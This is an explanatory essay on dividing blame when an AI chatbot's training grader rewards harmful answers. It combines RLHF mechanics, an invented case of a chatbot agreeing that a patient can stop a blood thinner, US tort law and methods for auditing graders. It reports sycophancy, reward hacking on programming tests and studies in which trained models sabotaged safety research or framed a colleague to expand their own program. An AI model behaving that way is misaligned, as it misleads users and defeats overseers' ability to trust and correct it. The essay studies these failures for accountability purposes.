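# Who Is to Blame When Training Rewarded an AI's Harmful Behavior

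## Graders, the parties behind them, and the law of shared fault

Companies train AI chatbots partly by scoring their answers. A grader, which may be a program, a human rater or a second AI model, scores each answer, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like those that scored well. This usually makes the chatbot more useful, but sometimes harmful answers get the highest scores, for instance when the grader rewards agreement and the user is wrong about something important. A chatbot that hurts somebody in this way has done what its training rewarded, so it did not malfunction in the ordinary sense, and probably nobody at the company wanted the harm. Somebody then has to divide the blame among people who made different choices at different times, often in different companies.

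### How a grader shapes a model

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building a model in stages. Developers first feed it enormous amounts of text, which gives it broad knowledge. Graders do most of their work in a later stage called post-training. The model produces several answers to a message, the grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to make the high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with another message.

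In mathematics or programming, the grader can be a program that checks the result. No program can check most conversation, so developers collect ratings from people and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The raters are no longer involved when the chatbot trains. The reward model grades the chatbot's answers by predicting the raters' taste, including any bad habits in it.

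Where would this process end if it worked perfectly? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described):

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

The old probability is how often the model gave that answer before this training. β sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the model's optimal response to its grader, meaning the mix of answers with the highest average score after a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Two answers with equal scores keep their old proportions, and an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero however well it would have scored. Pushing harder can therefore amplify the effect of a difference in scores, but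 that difference has to come from the grader.

Real models only approach this end point. The formula assumes perfect optimization, and Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited ratings, but developers have limited ratings, computing power and model size. A model can therefore fail to learn behavior that its grader rewarded. It can also learn behavior that the grader never rewarded, by carrying over something it learned elsewhere (misgeneralization), so a harmful answer does not prove, on its own, that the grader scored it highly.

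Institutions rewarded the wrong behavior long before AI, and the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in his 1975 paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted professors for research. Orphanages existed to find homes for children, but their budgets grew with the number of children they housed, so a director had reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr advised managers who complained about their staff to look first at what they were rewarding. That puts much of the responsibility on whoever sets the reward, but some remains with the orphanage director, who knew what an orphanage was for and could have acted on it.

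### An invented case

Suppose a developer has a chatbot whose grader scores answers from 0 to 10 for quality, a mix of helpfulness and safety. The developer wants people to like the chatbot more, so it has the grader add a second number to that score, predicted approval, which is how many users in ten would press the thumbs-up button. The predictions come from a reward model trained on ratings the developer bought from an outside supplier. The supplier's raters rated answers to messages they had written themselves, and they approved of answers that agreed with them far more often than answers that corrected them.

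An app company puts the chatbot into a health app without giving users a medical warning or instructing the chatbot to refer questions about medicines to a doctor. One user, who takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, writes that they feel fine and think they can stop the pills. The chatbot agrees and praises them for listening to their body. The leaflet in the pill box says not to stop without asking a doctor, but the user stops anyway and has a stroke three weeks later. The losses total $1 million.

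These are the scores for the two answers the chatbot might have given:

| Answer | Quality (old grader) | Predicted approval | Total (new grader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the user can stop | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Tells the user to ask a doctor first | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Suppose the starting model agreed 20 times in 100 and β is 0.5. The optimal response is to agree about 5 times in 100 under the old grader and about 53 times in 100 under the new one, with nothing else about the training changed. If the developer had counted approval at half weight, both answers would have scored 9.5.

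The numbers are made up, but the developer's choice is realistic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a reward model at Meta to predict when users would put a heart on an answer. They added it to training that already gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. When hearts had a weight of 0.1, users in a live test left 9.7% more of them, and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. When the weight was 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Safety scores slipped too. The model with the heavier weight also began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, because users tend to leave hearts on farewells. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the grader's designers did not want. OpenAI also added user feedback to its training signal for an April 2025 update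 to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

Tilted ratings like the supplier's also occur in practice. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. When they scored the replies with publicly available reward models, the agreeing ones scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Because the correcting replies scored higher on most questions, a developer who tested only a handful of examples could easily miss the problem. The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that raters produce more of this tilt when they judge answers to their own messages, since they may believe the mistake in the message.

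### Who might be to blame, and for what

The developer's grader designers chose to count approval and how much weight to give it. The supplier is a data curator, the party that selects, collects or labels the examples and ratings used in training. The app company is the deployer, which put the model into a product for other people. The user ignored a leaflet. Some would also consider the model a candidate for blame, since it gave the advice. If the model cannot bear blame and no human did anything bad enough to deserve it, the case has what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

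Such divisions of labor are common. Bengio and colleagues note that different developers sometimes handle different stages, and that one company may build a customer service chatbot on another company's model. They also note that the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, so an injured user may not know that the supplier exists.

"Who is to blame?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Who deserves blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and on what else they could have done. Who must pay is often a separate matter. If a delivery driver on company business carelessly hits someone, the employer may owe damages without having done anything wrong, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. Who must fix the problem depends mostly on who can. In the invented case, only the developer can change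 the grader, though the app company could add a warning the same afternoon. An engineer who joined the developer after the stroke might have a clear duty to repair the grader but deserve no blame for it.

The user can do much less. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that users may have trouble judging whether an AI system has a defect, and may be unable to change the system even when they find one. They connect this to the idea in the economics of law that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. That is a good basis for deciding who should pay but a weaker one for deciding who deserves blame, because the party that could have avoided a harm at the lowest cost may have had no way to foresee it.

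### The basic law

In the United States, who pays is mainly a matter of tort law, the rules for remedying harm that one party causes another. Most tort law is state law, so details vary by state.

Negligence is failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm to someone to whom the defendant owed care. The injured person has to prove each part of it:

- The defendant owed them a duty of care.
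- The defendant breached that duty.
- They suffered an injury that courts recognize. Courts are warier of purely financial losses than of bodily harm.
- The breach caused the injury. It must be true that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link must be direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

An AI developer's duty of care is easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Causation is harder to prove, because the user in the invented case has to show that a weight in a grader led to an answer on a phone, and that the answer led to a stroke. Foreseeability is also uncertain. The paper observes that courts sometimes call an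 injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay for it seems unfair.

Product liability also lets an injured person recover without proving carelessness. They must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was already defective, and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for this strictness is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than the person it hurt. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, sorts defects into three kinds, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the definitions. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like one truck with a badly fitted bolt. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and leaving it out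 made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced that risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

Courts take the categories seriously. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial over a Ford pickup because the jury instructions on manufacturing defects had not required a finding that the truck departed from Ford's specifications. A chatbot that learned exactly what its grader rewarded looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, and the health app's silence about medical advice looks like a warning defect. This assumes that a chatbot counts as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that the few courts to consider whether software is a product had mostly said no, unless it came inside a physical object.

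Then there is the user's own carelessness. Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility for one harm into percentages, the victim's included, and the victim's share comes off the award. The approach is now so common that the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* devotes a volume to apportioning liability. States disagree about when a victim's fault should end the claim altogether. The law firm chart Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), which the firm last updated in June 2026, sets out the rules. Applied to the $1 million loss, with three possible shares for the user, they give these awards:

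| Rule | States | User 20% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | 10 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Modified, with a bar at 51% | 25 | $800,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Modified, with a bar at 50% | 10 | $800,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | 4, and Washington, D.C. | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

South Dakota, the remaining state, allows recovery only when the victim's negligence was slight. Some states apply their scheme to negligence claims but not to product claims. In Minnesota, a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing if several defendants share the other half, which could easily happen in a case with a developer, a supplier and an app company. States also change their rules, as Louisiana did when it replaced pure comparative fault with a 51% bar from January 1, 2026.

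### The order of the steps

Anyone dividing the blame should first check whether the grader scored agreement above the harmless answers. If it didn't, something else caused the chatbot's behavior, and most of the case against whoever chose the approval weight fails. If it did, they should trace the score back to the choices that produced it: who added approval, who set its weight, who picked the raters and how the raters worked. They should then judge each party separately, including the user and the model, on what it knew or should have known and what it could have done instead. The percentages determine how much each party pays, but they should come last, because a figure like 40% for the developer means very little until someone can say what the developer did wrong and how that compares with what everyone else did.

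## Showing that the grader rewarded the harmful behavior

A grader rewarded a behavior if it scored that behavior above the harmless alternatives open to the model. A developer can check this by comparing scores, as long as it still has the grader. But developers often change graders, and a developer that has just withdrawn a bad update will probably also change the grader used to train it. An investigator should therefore secure the records before testing anything.

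### The records

- Every version of the grader from the training run, with the weight on each component and the date of each change.
- The ratings behind any reward model, the instructions the raters received, and a note of who wrote the messages they rated.
- Checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. The last one before the suspect change and the first one after it matter most.
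- The answers the model gave during training, with their scores. These should be kept as text. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, had training logs that held only hashes, short codes that identify a text without containing it, and had to study freshly generated answers instead of the originals.
- Test results from before the release, and the messages in which people decided to launch. They say little about what the grader rewarded, but they will matter later for judging what the developer knew.
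- The harmful conversation itself, and the system prompt, meaning the instructions that the app company gave the chatbot ahead of every conversation.

### Scoring the answers again

The most direct test is to give the original grader the harmful answer and a harmless one and compare the scores. In the invented case, the earlier table held one answer of each kind and simply added two scores. Suppose the investigators now obtain the real grader, which puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

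total = (1 − w) × old score + w × predicted approval

The old score is the earlier quality score, and w is the weight on approval. The investigators write many versions of each answer. The agreeing versions average 0.5 on the old score and 0.9 on approval, and the careful versions average 0.7 on the old score and 0.4 on approval.

| Weight on approval (w) | Careful answer | Agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
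|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 3 in 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 12 in 100 |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 20 in 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 36 in 100 |

The last column applies the formula for the optimal response to a model that agrees 20 times in 100 before training. β is 10 here, which has the same effect on this scale as 0.5 had on the earlier one. The two scores are equal when 0.7 − 0.3w = 0.5 + 0.4w, or w = 2/7. Training makes the chatbot agree less often than before if the weight is below 2/7, and more often if it is above. If the released version used 0.4, the grader rewarded the bad advice. At 0.2 it would not have, even though it would still have counted approval.

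OpenAI ran a test of this kind on a much less serious problem. Its models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. Investigators compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the creatures. One reward that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers with creatures higher, although nobody had intended to reward them.

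An easy mistake in this test is to use messages in which the user is right, because rewarding agreement with a correct user is not a fault in the grader. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

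An investigator should look at the top scores as well as the averages. Shapira and colleagues show that when training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can raise sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. They also tested whether the difference in average scores predicts behavior by having a model write several answers to each question and keeping the one its reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on questions where agreeing answers had the higher average, and less on the others.

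The choice of harmless alternative also matters. The chatbot praised the user as well as agreeing with them, and perhaps people press the thumbs-up button for the praise. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations like this by adding the suspected feature to the low-scoring answer, removing it from the high-scoring one, and checking whether each score moves as predicted. If the investigators add the same praise to the careful answer and its approval rises from 0.4 to 0.5, its total at w = 0.4 becomes 0.62, still short of 0.66. Praise then explains about half of the gap, and agreement seems to explain the rest. If approval rises to 0.7 instead, the kind but careful answer scores 0.70 and wins. That result would show that the grader was rewarding warmth rather than bad advice, and that the blunt careful answer was a poor comparison.

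Even a well-run score test shows only that there was an incentive. The model may not have learned from it, or may have agreed with users just as often before anyone added approval to the score.

### Comparing checkpoints

To find out whether the behavior changed, the investigators can give the user's message and a few hundred similar ones to the checkpoints from before and after the developer added approval. However, two research teams that did something similar with the same model in 2026 formed very different impressions.

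OLMo 3 7B is an open model whose makers publish its checkpoints and training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on OLMo and two other open models. It found that most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. The next stage is preference training, where the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. This stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo's sycophancy rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

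Both results can be right. Yang and colleagues also saw OLMo get worse at that stage on all three of their tests, though only by 2 to 4 points, and the two teams measured different things. Blank and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions that the model could answer, objected once, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues' closest test used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and OLMo already gave way about 60% of the time on that test before preference training began.

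So an investigator who chose the test after seeing the results could blame either stage. The best protection against this is to use the test closest to the incident, which here means asking about stopping a medicine.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time. This is a practical concern because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the GPT-4o episode to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

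### Retraining without the suspect part

The developer can separate them by repeating the training from the earlier checkpoint without the approval score and with everything else unchanged. This is the strongest test of cause and also the most expensive.

In about half of OLMo's preference pairs, a large model wrote one answer, a small model wrote the other, and the large model's answer automatically counted as better, without anyone judging either. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely to give way when a user objected. Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, and it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

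Reading the data would not have uncovered this, because the preference for sycophancy was spread thinly over many ordinary answers. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. An auditor looking for a single bad example would have cleared the dataset. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect.

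Retraining needs a control, because removing anything from training might change the result. Nautiyal trained a small model to respond to one nonsense word with another, by adding a bonus to some of the answers that contained the second word. Retraining without the answers that got the bonus cut the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing. But training also has a random element, and one retrained model proves very little when results vary widely between runs. In a later version of the experiment, runs with identical settings produced the behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

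Some methods use less computation by estimating the influence of each piece of training data from the adjustments it caused, but Nautiyal found them unreliable. In two of three runs, ranking training steps by the size of the adjustment, without considering the nonsense word, did at least as well as the best targeted method.

Another shortcut, deleting the suspect data and replaying the rest of the log, can give the wrong result. Rege (2026) explains in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that a chatbot in training learns from its own answers, so an early change affects its later answers. Replaying the log therefore feeds it answers that the changed model might never have given. Rege constructs an example in which replaying the log and rerunning the training give effects in opposite directions, so the chatbot has to write its own answers when it is retrained.

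If the developer does all this properly and the results match the table, they can be used to estimate the chance that this user would otherwise have received a careful answer. If removing approval cuts agreement from 36 in 100 to 3, then roughly nine in ten of the agreeing answers would have been careful ones, assuming that the change never turned a careful answer into an agreeing one. If the fair comparison is a grader that gives approval half the weight, agreement falls only to 12 in 100, and the figure is about two in three. The strength of the evidence on causation therefore depends on what the developer should have done instead, which retraining cannot settle. Retraining also cannot show that the user would have followed the careful answer.

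### Working without access

An injured user has none of these records. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, writes that linking a harmful output to a design choice requires at least the expertise and money to audit a system through its inputs and outputs, and ideally access to the system itself. Product liability law has ways to force disclosure or shift the burden of proof.

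An outsider can still send the user's message to the app a hundred times and count how often it agrees. If the developer sells direct access to the model, they can repeat the test without the app's system prompt, and if the developer still offers the previous version, they can test that too. A hundred attempts with each is enough to tell a 12% agreement rate from a 36% one, but twenty is not. They should test soon, because companies retire old versions.

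An outsider can also score the answers with public reward models, as Shapira and colleagues did. If most of these models score the agreeing answer higher, it is more plausible that the developer's grader did too, though it might be an exception. In the goblin case, users noticed the habit, but only OpenAI could check whether training had rewarded it.

### Four diagnoses

The tests can lead to four different conclusions, each of which sends the investigator to different people.

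| Diagnosis | What the tests find | Whom to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| The grader preferred the behavior | The harmful answer outscores the harmless ones, and retraining without the suspect part reduces the behavior | Those who chose the grader's parts and weights or supplied its ratings |
| The grader could not detect it | The answers score about the same, and the behavior stays near its starting rate | Those who decided what the grader would check, and those who trained the starting model |
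| It misgeneralized from something else | The harmful answer scores no higher, but the behavior grows in training and shrinks when retraining removes some other reward | Those who built the tasks with that other reward, and those who tested for side effects |
| Deployment produced it | The behavior appears in the app but not in the model without the app's instructions | The deployer, and sometimes the user |

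Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, a grader for a programming task might run tests that can't distinguish a real solution from a trick that makes the tests pass. On easy problems, both get full marks, so the grader fails to penalize cheating but doesn't favor it. On a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt fails and the trick passes, so the same flaw makes the grader favor cheating. An investigator who scored only the easy problems would miss this.

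The kind of grader also affects where to look for the cause. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a grader meant to check objective correctness favors wrong answers, somebody specified it badly. But a reward model that favors agreement may have been built as planned, in which case the place to look is the ratings.

Of the possible causes, deployment is the easiest to blame too soon. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit and could have passed for the whole explanation. But OpenAI also found that a training reward favored mentions of goblins. It then found that as these mentions increased in training with the "Nerdy" prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.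 The model had carried the rewarded habit into settings where the reward didn't apply.

The same could have happened with the pills. Suppose the grader scored careful answers higher on every medical question but rewarded agreement about films and holiday plans. A chatbot might learn to agree with people in general and carry that over to medicine. The score test on the pill answers would show no reward for the bad advice, yet retraining without the reward for approval would still make that advice rarer. The same people would have chosen the same weight for approval, but they would have found the harm harder to foresee.

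### Misbehavior that no grader scored

The best-known example of misgeneralization from reward hacking comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (RL is reinforcement learning), which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. Two later replications describe the design. The researchers taught models about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or through made-up documents added to the training text. They then trained the models on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked, and tested them on matters unrelated to passing programming tests.

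The models learned to cheat, which the grader had rewarded. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research, none of which the training tasks had rewarded. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broad misbehavior.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model, in its training prompt, that the cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the wider misbehavior. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies they tested. The usual explanation is that a model cheating with permission is just following instructions, whereas a model rewarded for cheating without permission is also practicing rule-breaking and may learn to break rules more generally. If so, the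 harm depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the reward, so an investigator needs the training prompts too.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. One measure came from a scenario in which the model, working as a trading assistant, could get its own program expanded by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. The five runs without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models with the prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

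The researchers then tried to give the model permission to reward hack in advance, by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. A developer who had only asked the model what it thought of reward hacking could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

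The other replication had more mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested four open models. They did not have Anthropic's models, its training tasks or the details of its methods. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described how, even though it asked them not to. The wider misbehavior was inconsistent. Two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, while other models barely changed. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit, and the worst results on two of the tests came from runs that used it.

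So reward hacking can cause broader misbehavior, but an investigator who finds hacking in the training logs can't assume that it caused the misbehavior in question. Repeating the training with the cheats disabled helps to check this, and both replications included that control. Golechha and colleagues found that one model drifted slightly toward misalignment even with the cheats disabled. Without the control, they would have attributed that drift to cheating.

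### Can anything count as rewarded?

A skeptic might say that this exercise can have only one result. This stage of training changes a model only through its scores, so whatever the model does, someone can look back and find a score that encouraged it. If a chatbot agrees with its users, they can say the grader rewarded agreement, and if it had argued, they could have said the grader rewarded independence.

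The objection holds against vague claims. "The grader rewards pleasing people" fits nearly anything a chatbot might do, and so explains none of it. Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then tested each explanation by adding and removing the feature it named. Only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed in both directions. Even a model the researchers had trained for the task passed less than half the time. An investigator who accepts a convincing explanation without testing it will probably be wrong more often than right.

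A claim that names the behavior, the alternatives and the grader can be shown to be false. For example, the claim that the grader rewarded agreement is false for most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested. We can also use such a claim to predict the effects of future training, for instance that more pressure will increase the behavior and that removing the reward will reduce it. But it doesn't establish whether the model was trying to earn reward. OpenAI notes that a model may move toward what its grader rewards because it infers that the user likes it.

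The skeptic should insist that, before scoring anything, the investigators write down the messages, the alternatives and the score gap that would count as a reward. Nautiyal set a standard in advance for whether one method could pick out the answers that contained the nonsense word. The method met that standard in none of three runs, although one run would have looked like a success on its own.

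## Tracing the reward to designers, data curators and benchmark makers

Suppose the tests show that the health chatbot's grader preferred the bad advice. The investigators then need to find out who was responsible for the formula that gave the agreeing answer 0.66 and the careful answer 0.58. For each part of the formula, they can ask who proposed it, who approved it, who could have refused it, and what information those people had. A decision belongs to whoever had the authority to choose differently, which may not include the engineer who typed 0.4 into a settings file.

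For the invented case, the map might look like this:

| Decision | Who made it | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count approval in the score | The developer's product managers | Planning documents |
| Give approval a weight of 0.4 | The head of the developer's training team | The grader's change log |
| Have raters judge answers to their own messages | The supplier | The contract and the rater instructions |
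| Accept the ratings without checking them for a tilt toward agreement | The developer's data team | The acceptance report, if there is one |
| Release the model | The developer's launch committee | Test results and minutes |
| Offer it in a health app without a warning | The app company | The system prompt and the app's screens |

The contract can change which company a decision is attributed to. If the developer had specified that raters should write their own messages, that decision would be the developer's, even though the supplier carried it out.

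### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert's October 2026 paper in the journal PNAS offers a general version of this map. Every machine learning system starts with a goal that a person chose, and people keep making deliberate choices before and after the model answers. Hilbert sorts those choices into five layers, numbered from zero.

| Layer | What people decide there | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
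| 0. Objective function | What the system should maximize | Adding approval to the score |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data, the model's architecture and the feedback | Buying and using the supplier's ratings |
| 2. Deployment | The product, its audience, the system prompt and the safeguards | Building a health app with no warning |
| 3. User interaction | What to ask, and with what instructions | Writing that the pills seem unnecessary |
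| 4. Continuing care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Checking the chatbot's medical answers after launch |

Hilbert's own table credits layer 1 to the AI developer alone, so anyone using it has to add a row for an outside supplier.

Hardly anyone in such a chain wants the harm, so Hilbert grades each party by how specific its intent was and how foreseeable the result was. In the paper's dice analogy, a manufacturer whose die can land only one way knows every roll in advance. A manufacturer of fair dice chooses only the odds, but if some rare run of rolls would cause damage, it should design against that or warn people. A chatbot is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and training sets the odds. The developer in the invented case chose a grader that raised agreement from about 3 in 100 to 36 in 100, even though it never chose the sentence the user read.

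Hilbert takes the grades of blame from criminal law, which ranks purpose as the most serious, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. If the launch committee had seen the figure of 36 and released the model anyway, its members would have acted with something close to knowledge or recklessness. If nobody had tested medical questions even though the danger was known, negligence would be the more likely description.

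The investigators then put three questions to each party:

- **Attribution.** Was this choice the party's own deliberate act, and under what description? The developer deliberately made the chatbot more likeable. It did not deliberately tell a heart patient to stop a blood thinner, even though the same act led to both.
- **Causation.** Did the choice contribute to the harm, and was harm of this general type foreseeable? Where training produced a behavior that nobody planned, Hilbert also asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
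- **Apportionment.** What share follows from the first two answers? If several choices produced a harm that nobody can split, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the whole award from any one wrongdoer.

Hilbert acknowledges that these questions are old, and contributes by showing that they apply to a reward function as readily as to a truck. The paper focuses more on holding companies responsible than on excusing them. Hilbert has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and the acknowledgments thank a lawyer who represents thousands of people suing social media companies.

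### Does the chain ever break?

Hilbert's boldest claim is that in current systems the chain of human intent from goal to output never breaks. This seems correct, but an unbroken chain is not enough for blame. If it were, everyone in the chain would be to blame, just as the people who mined the iron in a knife would be to blame for a stabbing. Hilbert avoids this by grading blame, and for most people in the chain the grade depends on what they could have foreseen.

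The link between designers and a harmful behavior can be weak, as it was for the open model OLMo 3 7B. Its makers deliberately counted a large model's answers as better than a small model's, and other researchers traced OLMo's sycophancy to that rule. But to foresee the sycophancy, the makers would have had to know how readily the large model gave way to objections, which they could hardly have learned from the individual examples.

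Hilbert says that having another model write the reward lengthens the chain at layers 0 and 1 but doesn't break it, and compares the situation to harm done by a child or a domesticated animal.

To test this, suppose that the developer in the invented case asks one model to write a scoring guide for health answers and another to apply it, instead of buying ratings. The guide gives points for "respecting the user's own judgment", and answers that agree with the user score highest. So far Hilbert is right, because people still chose to delegate, wrote the request, and could have read the guide. If they read it and missed the problem, they made a mistake of judgment. If nobody read it, their fault is easier to state, because reading it would have taken only a few minutes.

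Now suppose the model rewrites the guide thousands of times during training, producing more versions than anyone could read. The developer deliberately chose to run a process that it could not supervise closely. Whether that was careless depends on what it knew about such processes and how it checked the results. If it checked them well, nobody deserves much blame, and there is a responsibility gap even though human intent connects every step from the first request to the last answer.

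The comparison with animals supports the same conclusion. Under the traditional American rule, the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only after learning that it is dangerous, although many states are stricter with the owners of dogs that bite. Parents are usually liable for harm their children cause only if they were careless themselves or a special statute applies. In both cases, courts trace the harm to a responsible human and then consider what that person knew.

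Hilbert allows one exception, a system that replaces its goals with new ones that don't come from any human input, and says that no existing system can do this. It is hard to see how a system trained by people could. The claim that the chain back to people never breaks is therefore almost true by definition, and investigators should use it to list the people to question.

### Many hands inside one company

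The list of people who shaped a reward may be long. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands, in which a large group produces something harmful and the people closest to the accident are often not the ones who made the decisions behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the idea to machine learning at four levels. Two are within a single company, where nobody is responsible for every development decision and separate groups build separate parts. The other two come from software that depends on other software, and from hardware.

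Suppose product managers at the developer ask for a more likeable chatbot. The data team buys ratings and confirms that they arrived on time and in the right format. The training team picks a weight of 0.4 because users in a trial liked the result. The evaluation team tests medical knowledge with exam questions, in which no user expresses an opinion, and the scores don't drop. The launch committee sees good averages. Everyone can describe their own work as competent, but nobody had the job of checking how the new score affected the chatbot's answers to patients who were wrong.

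The company is generally liable for its employees' work, so a user seeking compensation rarely needs to identify the team at fault. Assigning blame is harder. It would be unfair to blame the training lead simply because 0.4 is the most visible number. The managers who divided the work and left the combination unchecked are often better candidates, since they decided how to arrange the work. A company can prevent some of these failures by naming one person who must approve any change to the grader as a whole.

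Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through such a process as a technical challenge that people can meet. They also warn that a company can shift blame onto users who take part in developing a system. A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could use this excuse. Users who press the button are indicating that they liked an answer, and few would think they were deciding what the chatbot tells people about blood thinners.

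With two companies involved, even good experiments will not yield neat shares. Suppose that raters judging messages written by other people would have been less fond of agreement, so that predicted approval was 0.6 for the agreeing answer and 0.5 for the careful one. The formula from the earlier tests then gives these rates of agreement after training:

| Weight on approval | Supplier's actual ratings | Ratings of other people's messages |
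|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| 0.2 | 12 in 100 | 6 in 100 |

The developer alone could have removed two-thirds of the bad answers by halving the weight, and the supplier alone could have removed nearly three-quarters by changing how it collected ratings. These fractions add up to more than one because the two choices caused the harm together. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, similarly asks whether a coding choice, the training data or several interacting parts caused a self-driving car to swerve to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. Dickinson thinks existing tort law can cope with AI but accepts that such cases strain it.

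### Who chose the label?

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented the best-known case of a bad data choice in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial program that health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Among patients with the same risk score from the program, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

The program predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the program ranked them as healthier. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help, but would have made up 46.5% without the disparity.

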